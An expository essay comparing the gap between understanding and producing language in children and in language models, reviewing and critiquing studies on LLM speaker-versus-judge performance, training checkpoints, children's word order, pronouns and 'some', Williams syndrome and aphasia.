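A toddler who understands "shoe" but never says it may have trouble controlling her tongue, or may not want to talk about shoes. Neither explanation applies to a language model, so if these were the only causes of the gap between comprehension and production, models should not have it. But Hu, Tan and colleagues found the gap in models too (*Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, 2025).

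Their explanation is that the two tasks have different structures. A speaker has to select one particular word, while a listener usually has to select a response in a fairly constrained situation. This is the difference between the 101 words and the 4 pictures in the example of the child, and it affects anything that chooses among options, including a language model.

Hu and colleagues found the gap in both text-only models and vision-language models, which also take in pictures. As in children, the gap was smaller after more training and larger for predicates than for nouns. The larger gap for predicates fits Alcock's finding in Kenya that verbs make up a much smaller share of the words children say than of the words they understand. Hu and colleagues reported the direction of each result but no numbers in a one-page conference abstract, so it is unclear whether the models' gap is nearly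 as large as a one-year-old's.

If the number of options causes the gap, the gap should shrink as a learner gets better. In the earlier example, the difference between pictures and words was 53 points when the child favoured the right item over each rival by four to one. If she favoured it by a thousand to one, the difference would be only 9 points. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes the related point that demanding tests hide more of what small models can do than of what larger ones can.

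If the number of options alone can produce a gap between comprehension and production, the gap is weak evidence of how a model thinks. In children, poor motor control may also contribute to the gap.

### The same items in two roles

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models in two roles on the same items. A "speaker" has to produce appropriate language, and a "listener" has to evaluate whether given language is appropriate. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download, such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

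The tasks concern pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on context and shared assumptions. For example, the question "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. Most people can see that "There is no king of France" is a good answer. To come up with it themselves, they have to notice the false presupposition, decide to challenge it and find the words.

For their false-presupposition task, Sieker and Zarrieß used German prompts on politically sensitive subjects. The speakers' answers came from earlier studies of three models, in which human annotators had marked each answer as accepting the false assumption, rejecting it or being unclear. Only a rejection counted as a correct answer. A listener received the prompt, an answer and a statement of the false assumption, and had to give the answer one of the same three labels.

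The word-choice task, also in German, is based on a principle that linguists call Maximize Presupposition, which says that someone who could use either of two expressions should use the one that presupposes more. For example, people should say "the sun" rather than "a sun" when everyone knows there is only one. In the task, the speaker read a short story with a word missing and chose between two words, such as "the" and "a" or "both" and "all". The listener read the story with one of the words filled in and judged whether the sentence was appropriate.

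The deduction task was in English and involved colours. An item might state that a box holds a blue marble only if it also holds a green one, and that it holds a blue one. The listener would judge whether it follows that the box holds a green marble. The speaker would fill in the colour missing from the conclusion. Any colour that made the conclusion valid counted, so "blue" would also be correct.

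The table shows the percentage of correct responses for seven of the models.

| Model | Word choice: listener | Word choice: speaker | Deduction: listener | Deduction: speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| LLaMA-8B | 32 | 45 | 51 | 3 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 98 | 42 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 67 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 97 | 41 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 100 | 5 | 32 |
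| GPT-5 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On word choice, 10 of the 14 models did better as listeners than as speakers, including Qwen-3-14B, which scored 56 points higher as a listener. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better as speakers, by 18 and 14 points. On deduction, six models did better as listeners, six did better as speakers, and two did equally well in both roles.

The false-presupposition task tested three models on two sets of prompts, and in five of the six comparisons the model did better as a listener than as a speaker. As a speaker, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its answers to one set and 10% to the other, but as a listener it chose the right label 33% and 38% of the time. GPT-4o was slightly better as a speaker on one set (84% against 78%) and much worse on the other (38% against 63%).

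Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are substantially better listeners than speakers. Their safer conclusion is that a good score in judging is not evidence of equal skill in producing.

### How much of the listener's advantage is real

Some of the models may have been guessing as listeners. Guessing among three labels gives the right answer a third of the time, which is about how often Mistral-7B was right about false presuppositions. A speaker can't reject a false assumption by guessing. In the deduction task, a guessing listener would score 50%, and every model except GPT-5 scored 56% or less. LLaMA-8B did 48 points better as a listener than as a speaker, but it scored 51% as a listener, which is about chance, and 3% as a speaker. Even M-Prometheus-14B, which its developers trained specifically to grade other models' output, judged only 43% of the deductions correctly.

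The false-presupposition task also favors the listener, whose prompt identifies the false assumption. The speaker has to notice it without help, and the earlier studies did not instruct the speaker to look for false assumptions. A fairer test would identify the false assumption for both roles or for neither.

Other scores mostly measure whether a model followed formatting instructions. Sieker and Zarrieß asked for a single word or label and used software to read the responses. In the deduction task, the software couldn't read any of the answers Qwen-3-14B gave as a speaker, so the table shows 0%. It could read only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments, and since the model scored 5%, nearly all of those must have been right.

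The same problem affects the 56-point gap for Qwen-3-14B on word choice. The software could read 82% of the model's responses as a listener and 66% as a speaker. The listener score was 98%, which is possible only if unreadable responses were left out. If they were counted as errors for the speaker, as they apparently were in the deduction task, the speaker score of 42% means that about 64% of the readable responses were correct. Counting only readable responses for both roles would then reduce the gap to about 34 points.

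But these objections don't explain all of the advantage. The word-choice task gives the speaker and the listener two options each, so neither guessing nor the number of options favours the listener. Almost all the responses from Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o were readable, and these models still did between 22 and 36 points better as listeners than as speakers.

The results by item type suggest why. Most of the models tended to write "a" even when it was wrong, perhaps because the story had already used "a". Where the right word was "the", speakers often scored at or below chance, while listeners were nearly perfect. Where the right word was "a", most of the listener's advantage disappeared. These models could identify "a" as wrong in a finished sentence but still wrote it themselves, much like the boy who said "fis" but objected when an adult did.

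GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't have this habit and chose the right word every time. Their lower scores as listeners aren't good evidence that they produce what they can't understand, because the speaker arguably has the easier job in this task. The speaker sees both words side by side, while the listener sees only one sentence and has to think of the better alternative. A listener might also accept a slightly odd sentence as "appropriate" because its meaning is clear. Sieker and Zarrieß can't rule this out because they used only one wording of the question per task.

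The strongest models thus usually lose the listener's advantage or reverse it. On word choice, GPT-4.1 was about equally good in both roles. Hu and colleagues would predict a gap of roughly this size, but their explanation doesn't predict a reversal.

### When a correct judgment predicts a wrong answer

Averages can't show whether a model succeeds in both roles on the same items, so Sieker and Zarrieß added an item-level analysis. For each model they calculated

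$$\Delta_{\text{cond}} = P(\text{speaker correct} \mid \text{listener correct}) - P(\text{speaker correct} \mid \text{listener wrong})$$

If a model used the same knowledge in both roles, we would expect the number to be positive, because the model would tend to succeed in both on the items it knew about. On word choice, the number could be calculated for 12 models, and it was negative for 10 of them and zero for the other two. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and 100% of the items it had misjudged.

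Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a violation may even interfere with choosing the right word. The habit of writing "a" is a simpler explanation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 items need "the" and 100 need "a", and that within each type, success in one role is unrelated to success in the other.

| Right word | Listener correct | Speaker correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the" (100 items) | 95% | 20% |
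| "a" (100 items) | 80% | 95% |

The listener judges 175 items correctly, and the speaker gets 95 of these right (54%). The listener misjudges 25 items, and the speaker gets 20 of these right (80%). The speaker therefore scores 26 points lower on the items the listener judges correctly, even though a correct judgment doesn't make the speaker less accurate. The gap comes entirely from mixing two types of item, one hard for speakers and the other harder for listeners.

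Several of the real values also rest on very few items. Olmo-2-13B has the most extreme value on word choice, −72 points, but it misjudged only about 1% of the items, at most five. Claude Sonnet 4.5's value of +60 on deduction depends on about nine readable judgments.

A listener that always gives the same answer can produce a large positive or negative $\Delta_{\text{cond}}$. If it answers "true" to every deduction, it is right about all the valid conclusions and wrong about all the others, so $\Delta_{\text{cond}}$ only compares the speaker's success on these two groups of items. If it always answers "false", the value is the same size with the opposite sign. Biases like these might explain why the values for deduction range from −55 for Mistral-7B to +98 for M-Prometheus-14B when both listeners were close to chance.

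The same caution applies to the best evidence that the two abilities go together. On one set of false presuppositions, GPT-4o had rejected the assumption in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and 3% of the cases it misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß restricted this task to the three models whose own answers had human labels, so each model was presumably grading its own answers. A model could produce this apparently close link by labelling nearly all its answers as rejections, because it would then nearly always be right when it had rejected the assumption and wrong when it hadn't. On this reading, GPT-4o recognised only about one in ten of its own failures.

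The item-level results support the practical warning that a model's score as a judge is a poor guide to which items it will get right as a speaker. They don't establish that judging and producing are independent, or that one interferes with the other. A better test would compare the two roles within each type of item and show every listener both good and bad versions.

### Which ability appears first

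All of these experiments measure the abilities of finished models. To study whether comprehension or production develops first, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, which found that an OLMo-2 model first produced well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, also tested the model on minimal pairs, which require far less knowledge than school science. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The model's scores rose at about the same time as the quality of its writing, so by this measure neither ability came first.

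Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, tracked both abilities in much smaller models. They trained each model on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears between the ages of two and five. The models had the same design but learned from different kinds of text, including transcripts of adults talking to children and educational web pages. The researchers saved each model after 1% and 10% of its training and after each of three passes through the text.

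They tested production by having the models complete 100 sentence openings, half from children's speech and half from the web, and using another language model to judge whether the resulting sentences were acceptable. They tested what they call comprehension with minimal pairs. After 10% of training, the model trained on speech to children completed "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web-trained model continued it with "be a few of the world".

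The final scores were as follows. BLiMP covers many kinds of grammatical rule, and MultiBLiMP covers agreement, as between a subject and its verb.

| Training text | Acceptable endings, children's openings | Acceptable endings, web openings | BLiMP | MultiBLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 58.6% |
| Artificial dialogues with children | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 57.4% |
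| Mixture of speech, subtitles, books and other text | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 82.6% |
| Web sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| Educational web pages | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 91.0% |

The web-trained model had the best scores on both sets of minimal pairs but wrote the fewest acceptable sentences, even when the openings came from the web. It wrote almost nothing acceptable until it had gone through its training text once. The models trained on real or artificial speech to children improved steeply at writing between 1% and 10% of training, before minimal-pair scores improved most. If minimal pairs measure comprehension, these models learned to produce sentences before they learned to understand them, while children who hear the same kind of speech learn to understand first.

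It is doubtful that these tests measure comprehension and production. A model can prefer the grammatical sentence without knowing what either sentence means, and it can produce an acceptable completion without expressing anything. The tests also differ in difficulty. A three-year-old might say "I like to play with my toys", while BLiMP includes constructions that few three-year-olds ever use.

Sentence length gives the child-speech models a further advantage. The web-trained model wrote sentences of 15 to 20 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each word right, 83% of its six-word sentences would have no mistakes, but only 58% of its 18-word sentences would. Length can't be the only reason, though, because the model trained on very short web sentences also did badly.

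Bunzeck and Zarrieß attribute the difference partly to the repetitive patterns in speech to children, such as "Give me the" followed by an object's name. After "Give me the", the most likely next word had a probability of 17% in the model trained on speech to children, where it was "one", and 0.5% in the model trained on short web sentences. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, was 6.0 bits for the child-speech model and 8.3 bits for the other, equivalent to choosing among 64 and about 315 equally likely words. This fits the explanation by Hu and colleagues rather well, since production is easier when a learner has fewer plausible words to choose from.

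Tests that involve meaning give a different order. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand the meaning that a sentence pattern carries. In "She sneezed the napkin off the table", for example, the pattern tells us that the napkin moved, although "sneeze" doesn't normally mean moving something. In OLMo-2 models, scores on BLiMP levelled off after about 50 billion tokens, while understanding of these patterns took longer to develop. Together with the early appearance of well-formed prose, this supports the claim that models write before they understand. But again the two tests cover different material, since a model can write grammatical prose for a long time without using a sentence like the one about the napkin.

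In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared choosing an answer with writing one on the same material. They used made-up words, as Jean Berko had done with children in 1958. A prompt might define four endings, with "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives examples of three of the four combinations, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to work out the fourth, "wug-or-nak" for many big wugs. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised them.

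OLMo-2-7B began to beat chance at choosing the right form from four options after about 1.5 trillion tokens of training, or 1.8 trillion for a second set of items. On the same material, it could write the right form without seeing any options only after about 3.6 trillion tokens, about twice as much training.

The model showed signs of using the question properly well before either of these points. Early in training it tended to copy the closest example and favour "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues blocked its access to one part of the prompt at a time and measured how much this changed its preference between the copied answer and the right one. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question began to affect that preference more than the misleading ending in the example did. Accuracy was still no better than chance, so the answers alone would not have shown the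 change.

At that stage the model could already write combinations that appeared in the prompt, but it could not choose the missing one until hundreds of billions of tokens later. A researcher who compared its writing of familiar combinations with its choice of new ones would conclude that production came first. Researchers may be making the same mistake when they compare the date of a model's first fluent prose with its scores on difficult tests.

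This evidence also has limits. The task is artificial, and the figures for choosing and writing come from one model. A model can beat chance with four options by having only a slight preference for the right one, but to write the form it must get every part right, so partial knowledge will show up earlier in choosing. The timing also depends on practice. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model further on data in which documents with similar puzzles made up 3%, and within 50 million tokens it went from almost never writing the missing form to doing so 56% of the time.

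### Why both sides can be right

West and colleagues compare a model with people, while Hu and colleagues and Sieker and Zarrieß compare a model's performance on two different tasks. The invented model A fits both findings, since it understands better than it writes but less well than a person who writes equally well.

The two studies also classify similar tasks differently. West and colleagues count GPT-4's choice of a summary from a list of four as understanding, while Sieker and Zarrieß count GPT-5's choice of "the" from a list of two as production. Both labels are defensible, since picking a word to complete a sentence is a small part of writing one, but a model that is good at choosing from lists will appear good at understanding in one study and good at production in the other.

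How hard production is also depends on how much freedom the model has. When West and colleagues gave GPT-4 strict rules, it was often better at checking than at writing. A model that has to challenge a false assumption or supply one missing word has similarly little room to avoid the difficulty.

The two positions conflict only over the stronger claim, often drawn from the paradox, that models write better than they understand. The word-choice results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closest to supporting it, but the "speaker" there was answering a multiple-choice question.

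## How general the human order is

Children understand their early words before they say them. But in some parts of grammar, they speak correctly for months or even years while still failing tests of whether they understand the same forms. The best-studied examples are word order, pronouns such as "him", and the word "some". These cases complicate the claim that language models reverse the human order, which assumes that people have only one.

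### Who is pushing whom

In 1975 Robin Chapman and Jon Miller published an experiment with English-speaking children aged 20 to 32 months. The children heard sentences and acted them out with toys. They were usually right when a living thing acted on an object. With sentences such as "The boat is pulling the girl", they were right only about half the time, and when they were wrong they made the girl pull the boat. In another task the experimenter acted out events and the same children described them. They put the words in the right order more than 80% of the time, and it made little difference whether the thing doing the pulling was alive.

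Acting out a sentence is hard for small children, who have to remember the sentence, pick up the right toys and move them correctly. In *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020) therefore repeated the comparison in Dutch with easier comprehension tests. (In a transitive construction, someone or something acts on someone or something else.) They tested 32 children (15 two-year-olds and 17 three-year-olds) and 41 adults. In Dutch, as in English, the subject usually comes first and nouns have no endings to show who is acting.

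The 16 test sentences described animals and vehicles pushing or pulling one another. In the picture selection task, a child heard a sentence such as "The car is pushing the cow", saw two animated pictures, one with the car pushing and one with the cow pushing, and pointed to the one that matched. In the looking task, the child only watched the pictures while a camera tracked her eyes. In the speaking task, she saw a single picture and told a hand puppet whose eyes were closed what was happening. Adults did the speaking task and the picture selection task, where they pressed a key instead of pointing.

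The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the children.

| Sentence | Age 2: choosing the picture | Age 2: speaking | Age 3: choosing the picture | Age 3: speaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cow is pushing the dog | 40 | 100 | 73 | 93 |
| The dog is pushing the bus | 72 | 90 | 79 | 96 |
| The car is pushing the cow | 48 | 60 | 54 | 92 |
| The bus is pushing the car | 54 | 73 | 71 | 88 |
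| All sentences | 54 | 81 | 70 | 92 |

Adults chose the right picture 97% of the time and always used the right word order. The two-year-olds did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two pictures. The three-year-olds did better but still chose the wrong picture for nearly a third of the sentences. When Cannizzaro and Hendriks counted only items for which a child had given a usable response in both tasks, the three-year-olds chose the right picture 71% of the time and used the right word order 93% of the time.

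The figures for two-year-olds' speech come from only five children. The other ten gave too few usable sentences, which Cannizzaro and Hendriks acknowledge as a serious loss of data. Usable sentences could be incomplete. If a child left out the car and said only the equivalent of "pushes the cow", this counted as correct because the verb came before the object. The speaking score therefore measures whether children put words in the right order when they managed to say enough of them, not whether they could describe the picture. If silence had counted as a mistake, the two-year-olds might well have scored higher on comprehension than on speaking.

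This scoring also removes much of speakers' usual disadvantage, because a child who has already found "car" and "cow" only has to decide which comes first. That makes the two tasks more similar in difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the three-year-olds were so much better at speaking.

### One grammar, two directions

Cannizzaro and Hendriks explain the difference with Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993. The theory describes a grammar as a set of ranked constraints. People can break a constraint, but only to satisfy one that ranks higher. Languages share the same constraints but rank them differently, and a child learning a language has to work out its ranking.

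The word order constraint requires the subject to come before the object, and the animacy constraint requires a living subject and a nonliving object. A listener knows the sentence and has to choose a meaning, and a speaker does the reverse. The table compares the options.

| Task | Option | Word order | Animacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding "The car is pushing the cow" | The car pushes the cow | satisfied | broken |
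| | The cow pushes the car | broken | satisfied |
| Describing a car that pushes a cow | "The car is pushing the cow" | satisfied | broken |
| | "The cow is pushing the car", with the cow meant as the object | broken | broken |

Adults rank word order above animacy, so when they hear the sentence, they choose the first meaning, even though cars are less likely than cows to act on purpose. A child who ranks animacy higher chooses the second meaning and misunderstands the sentence.

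When the same child speaks, her mistaken ranking doesn't cause an error. The car is doing the pushing whichever sentence she chooses, so both sentences break the animacy constraint equally and only word order can decide between them. The object-first sentence is a plausible option, since Dutch speakers do sometimes put the object first, with a special intonation. She says "The car is pushing the cow", as an adult would. If somebody said the same sentence back to her, she would think that the cow was pushing.

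The child's ranking would be right for some languages. In Awtuw, a Papuan language, listeners take the noun higher in animacy as the subject unless an ending marks it as the object. Animacy also seems to affect Dutch adults slightly. In the picture selection task, they took about 0.3 seconds longer to choose the right picture when the subject was a vehicle.

The account correctly predicts that children understand a sentence better when the subject is alive or the object isn't. Its detailed predictions are less accurate. A child who strictly ranked animacy first would always misunderstand "The car is pushing the cow" and would get the other three kinds of sentence right. With the cow and the dog, for example, both meanings fit the animacy ranking equally well, so word order should decide between them. The three-year-olds' scores roughly fit this pattern, with 54% for the car and the cow and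 71% to 79% for the rest. But the two-year-olds did worst with the cow and the dog. A gradual change in ranking could explain scores between 0 and 100%, but not this result.

Animacy also affected the children's speech, which the account did not predict. They were more likely to use the right order when the subject was an animal. Cannizzaro and Hendriks suggest that words for living things may be easier to retrieve from memory, which would mean that animacy affects speaking and listening for different reasons.

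### Whether hard tests hide what children know

Elizabeth Bates and two colleagues argued in 1995 that the difference between speaking and understanding in studies such as Chapman and Miller's comes from the methods used. In their view, acting out sentences is so difficult that it hides what children know about word order, while repeating memorised phrases makes children sound more advanced than they are.

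Evidence from infants supports the first part of this objection. In the looking experiments with Big Bird and Cookie Monster, children were already following word order at 17 months. Both characters are alive, so the children had only word order to work out who was doing what to whom. They are unlikely to have lost this ability a year later.

Cannizzaro and Hendriks don't dispute that infants are sensitive to word order, but they think older children still make mistakes when another clue, such as animacy, competes with it. This explanation fits the example of the boat and the girl, but not that of the cow and the dog, which are both alive, as are Cookie Monster and Big Bird.

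The difference in measures may explain more. A slight preference is enough for a group of infants to look reliably longer at the right video, while a child who points has to choose one picture every time. Dutch may also be harder than English in this respect, since only about 70% of its main clauses begin with the subject.

The looking task tested whether pointing was the problem. If it was, children who only had to watch should have looked at the pictures much as adults do. Within a second of hearing the first noun, adults aimed almost 80% of their looks at the correct picture. The children also looked at it more as the sentence went on, but it never got more than 60% of their looks in the three seconds that Cannizzaro and Hendriks analysed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the adults were looking for a picture to select and the children had no reason to prefer the correct one. Cannizzaro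 and Hendriks admit that three-year-olds may have been bored, but add that boredom with this task can't explain the same children's mistakes in pointing.

Cannizzaro and Hendriks reject the second part of the objection because a child could not work out from a memorised phrase whether to mention the car or the cow first. While speaking, children looked first at the animal or vehicle that was pushing and then at the one being pushed, as adults did, but more slowly. They take this as a sign that children and adults produce sentences in the same way.

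The eye movements also suggest that a child could usually get the word order right without using a rule about subjects, simply by naming things in the order she looked at them. She had just heard similar sentences in the looking task, which the researchers put first partly to demonstrate the pattern. Children also did better with "push" than with "pull", and better when the action ran to the left, which suggests that what they noticed in the picture affected what they said. A listener gets no such help from the pictures, because one shows the car pushing and the other shows the cow pushing, and she needs the sentence to choose between them.

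The most likely interpretation is that children have some knowledge of word order before they are two but take years to rely on it consistently. Speaking hides this weakness because the speaker already knows who is doing what. The comprehension test may exaggerate it, but three-year-olds who point to the wrong picture 30% of the time have probably not mastered the sentence as well as their speech suggests.

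### Accepting what they would never say

In the second example, comprehension lags behind production for much longer. English-speaking children use "him" correctly in conversation by about age three. Yet until about six, many accept "The elephant is hitting him" as a description of an elephant hitting itself, although they understand "himself" by four. Some mistakes with "him" continue until ten or eleven.

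Kuijper, Hartman and Hendriks (2021), in *Children’s Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition*, tested 121 Dutch-speaking children aged 6 to 12, of whom 47 had autism, 36 had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 38 had neither. The children saw a picture, heard a sentence and said whether the two matched. When the picture showed an elephant hitting itself and the sentence contained "him", the children without a diagnosis correctly said no 87% of the time. Children with autism did so 84% of the time and those with ADHD 75%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. All three groups were almost perfect with "himself", so their errors with "him" didn't just come from a tendency to say yes.

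The children made almost no mistakes when they described such pictures themselves. Pictures of one animal hitting another are a weaker test of this than pictures of an animal hitting itself, because 95% of the children's descriptions used a noun ("the elephant is hitting the crocodile") and avoided the pronoun, as adults' descriptions mostly do. When an animal was hitting itself, the children almost always said "himself" rather than "him", so some of them accepted a description that they would not have given.

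Petra Hendriks and Jennifer Spenader explain this as a failure to consider the speaker's choices. On their account, the constraints of the grammar allow both meanings of "him". An adult listener reasons, quickly and without noticing, that a speaker who meant the elephant itself would have said "himself". The speaker doesn't need this step, because the same constraints already favour "himself" for that meaning. In Hendriks (2016), *Cognitive Modeling of Individual Variation in Reference Production and Comprehension*, a computer model carries out these steps one after another, and each takes time. A listener too slow to finish the last step is left with both meanings. Practice speeds up the process by merging several steps into one.

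If this is right, children who are good at working out what others think should do better with pronouns. Kuijper and colleagues found that they did. So did children who were good at stopping themselves from pressing a button, a skill that may help with rejecting the wrong meaning. A test of working memory showed no such relationship, which counts against a rival theory that children can't hold enough information in mind to compare the two meanings. But older children are better at all of these things, and once Kuijper and colleagues took age into account, neither relationship remained statistically significant.

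The size of the delay depends heavily on the test. *The DPBE in English* (Klobucar, 2024), whose title uses linguists' abbreviation for this delay, reports that Conroy and colleagues argued in 2009 that many earlier experiments had pushed English-speaking children towards the wrong meaning. When they made every character an equally plausible candidate for "him", the delay disappeared. *Coherent discourse solves the pronoun interpretation problem* (Spenader, Smits and Hendriks, 2008) found much the same in Dutch when the preceding sentences made it clear whom the pronoun was about. *Slowed Speech Input has a Differential Impact on On-line and Off-line Processing* (Love, Walenski and Swinney, 2009) describes earlier studies in which four-year-olds handled pronouns much as adults do while they were still hearing the sentence, though tests that asked for an answer afterwards indicated a delay.

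Children learning German or a Romance language such as Spanish don't show the delay, and nobody has explained why German should differ from Dutch. Hendriks has co-written many of the studies that support the delay, but researchers elsewhere report it too. *Comparison of Grammar in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* also describes trouble with pronouns until about age six as a robust finding. The delay seems to be real in some languages, but a more natural context can make it much smaller or remove it.

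The word "some" is a similar case. Adults who hear that some of the roses are red usually infer that not all of them are. This inference is called an implicature, because the sentence implies it without stating it. The sentence is still literally true if every rose is red, and children tend to accept it then until at least age four or five.

Children use "some" much more precisely than they interpret it. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* (Mognon, Sprenger and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment by Katsos and Smith in which children listened to a character called Mr. Caveman. When all of the carrots had been picked up and he said that some of them had, most children told him he was right. When the same children described such scenes themselves, they used "all" or another suitable expression. In a study of 2,883 sentences with "some" from five English-speaking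 children, one child was using the word to mean "not all" at two years and three months, in sentences like "The puzzle is missing some pieces", and the others did so by about three.

Mognon and colleagues explain the difference in the same way as the one with pronouns. A speaker who sees three red roses out of five can't truthfully say "all", so she says "some" without having to think about her listener. A listener who hears "some" has to consider that the speaker could have said "all" and chose not to. Saying "some" correctly therefore doesn't require the inference that the comprehension test measures. The child produces the word before she can draw that inference, but this doesn't mean that she produces a meaning she can't understand.

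Katsos and Smith proposed a simpler explanation, that children notice the poor choice of words but don't think it bad enough to call wrong. Mognon and colleagues object that children are not generally so tolerant. Even 18-month-olds try to correct an adult who misunderstands their request but happens to hand over the right toy. Mognon and colleagues also point out that five-year-olds take longer than adults to work out the implicature, which suggests a real difficulty.

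But the results for "some" change so much from test to test that tolerance probably plays a part. In one study, 11-year-olds rejected statements such as "Some giraffes have long necks" only 15% of the time, and adults 59%. In another, which used pictures, six-year-olds almost matched adults, at 83% against 87%. Five-year-olds who had failed that test by accepting the worse sentence when they heard it alone picked the better description 95% of the time when they heard both a "some" sentence and an "all" sentence.

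Mr. Caveman's listeners and the children who said whether "him" matched a picture were all judging sentences. A person can understand a sentence and still judge it by a more lenient standard than the researcher does. These two cases therefore give less support to the idea that children speak before they understand than to the idea that their speech is more precise than their judgments.

With words for days, children come closer to speaking without understanding. According to *The Development of Temporal Concepts* (Zhang and Hudson, 2018), children begin to say "tomorrow" at about two and a half and "yesterday" at about three. In one experiment, children played with different toys on successive days, and a researcher asked them for the toy "from yesterday" or the one "for tomorrow". Two-year-olds barely understood either word, three-year-olds did better with "yesterday", and four-year-olds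 understood both. Harder tests, in which children have to combine such words with the tense of a verb, give estimates of up to five and a half for the age at which children understand them.

One child of two and a half used expressions such as "next Monday" and "last night" grammatically but for the wrong times. Someone who didn't know the family's plans might not have noticed the mistake. A researcher who counted grammatical sentences would conclude that the child produced these expressions before understanding them. But if production means putting a meaning into words, the child had not yet produced "next Monday" at all.

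### Williams syndrome

The Oxford CDI can't detect words that a child says without understanding. This is a particular problem for research on Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, because parents of children with the syndrome have told researchers that their children say many words they don't understand.

In *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) collected Oxford CDI forms for 67 British children with Williams syndrome, aged seven months to six years, and compared these children with 1,210 typically developing children between one and two years old. Children with the syndrome learn words late, so the researchers compared children by how many words they understood rather than by age. They used the typical children's data to predict how many words a child would say, given how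 many she understood.

Of the 67 children with Williams syndrome, 47 said more words than predicted. About half would have done so if they had followed the typical pattern. Only 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 15 with fragile X syndrome, another genetic condition, exceeded the prediction, so late language development alone does not explain the smaller gap between understanding and speaking in Williams syndrome. Age could still play some part, because a child with Williams syndrome who understands 100 words is usually older than a typical child who does, and may have better control of her mouth.

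The study found a reduced gap between comprehension and production in children with Williams syndrome, but they still understood more words than they said. The form used could not have revealed a reversal. Earlier research doesn't establish a reversal either. In one study, 76 older children with the syndrome scored higher on comprehension than on production, relative to typical children.

To explain the smaller gap, D'Souza and colleagues built a neural network with two parts, one for the sounds of words and one for the sight of objects. Each part was a grid of 144 artificial neurons, in which neighbouring neurons learned to respond to similar inputs. They trained the network on 20 invented words, with eight versions of each sound and eight versions of each object. When a sound and a sight occurred together, the connections between the neurons that responded to them grew stronger. The researchers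 tested comprehension by presenting a sound and checking whether the network activated the right object, and production by presenting an object and checking for the right sound.

The standard version of the network was better at comprehension than at production because the objects in its input varied much more than the sounds. The researchers designed the input this way because dogs look very different from one another, while the word "dog" always sounds fairly similar. The network therefore finds it harder to get from a particular dog to the word than from the word to a suitable dog. Clumsy articulation can't be the cause, since the network has no mouth to control, and neither can a larger number of options, since both tests involve the same 20 categories.

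The researchers then altered the network in 17 ways, looking for a version that learned words slowly and had a smaller gap between comprehension and production. The only version that did both had smaller grids and noisier input, and neighbouring neurons in its visual part no longer learned together properly. As a result, it stored each dog separately instead of forming a general idea of a dog. Its gap, added up over all of training, was about half the standard version's.

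This is a plausible account of how a visual difficulty could change the balance between understanding words and saying them. It fits what researchers know about vision in Williams syndrome and doesn't require a special talent for language. But D'Souza and colleagues chose the successful version from 17 candidates because it resembled the children, so the resemblance is weak evidence that children's brains work this way. For stronger evidence, they would need a new prediction, for example that children with poorer visual categories have a smaller gap between understanding and speaking, and a test that counts words children say without understanding.

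### Fluent speech after brain damage

Some adults lose much of their comprehension but still speak fluently. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients with damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the ear. They spoke at a normal speed but had great trouble understanding others. Doctors now call this Wernicke's aphasia. Grammar often survives it better than vocabulary does. Bates, Friederici and colleagues (1988), in *On the Preservation of Word Order in Aphasia*, note that English speakers with aphasia, fluent or not, generally retain word order much better than grammatical endings or the ability to find words.

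Speech can be fluent without being good, however. People with Wernicke's aphasia often use the wrong word or an invented one, and their sentences may convey very little. They resemble a model that writes fluent nonsense more than one that writes an excellent summary and then answers a question about it wrongly.

Semantic dementia is a closer match. This progressive disease destroys knowledge of what words mean, but in its earlier stages people still speak fluently and grammatically. A patient may hold an ordinary conversation and then ask what a common word means. Even so, patients usually find it harder to name a picture than to pick the picture that matches a name, so their comprehension of individual words still tends to be better than their production.

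Stromswold and Lichtenstein's *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children* describes two children who had essentially no speech but understood it without difficulty. One of them, whom the linguist Eric Lenneberg had studied, was born unable to control the muscles used for speaking. Children can therefore learn to understand language without practising it aloud.

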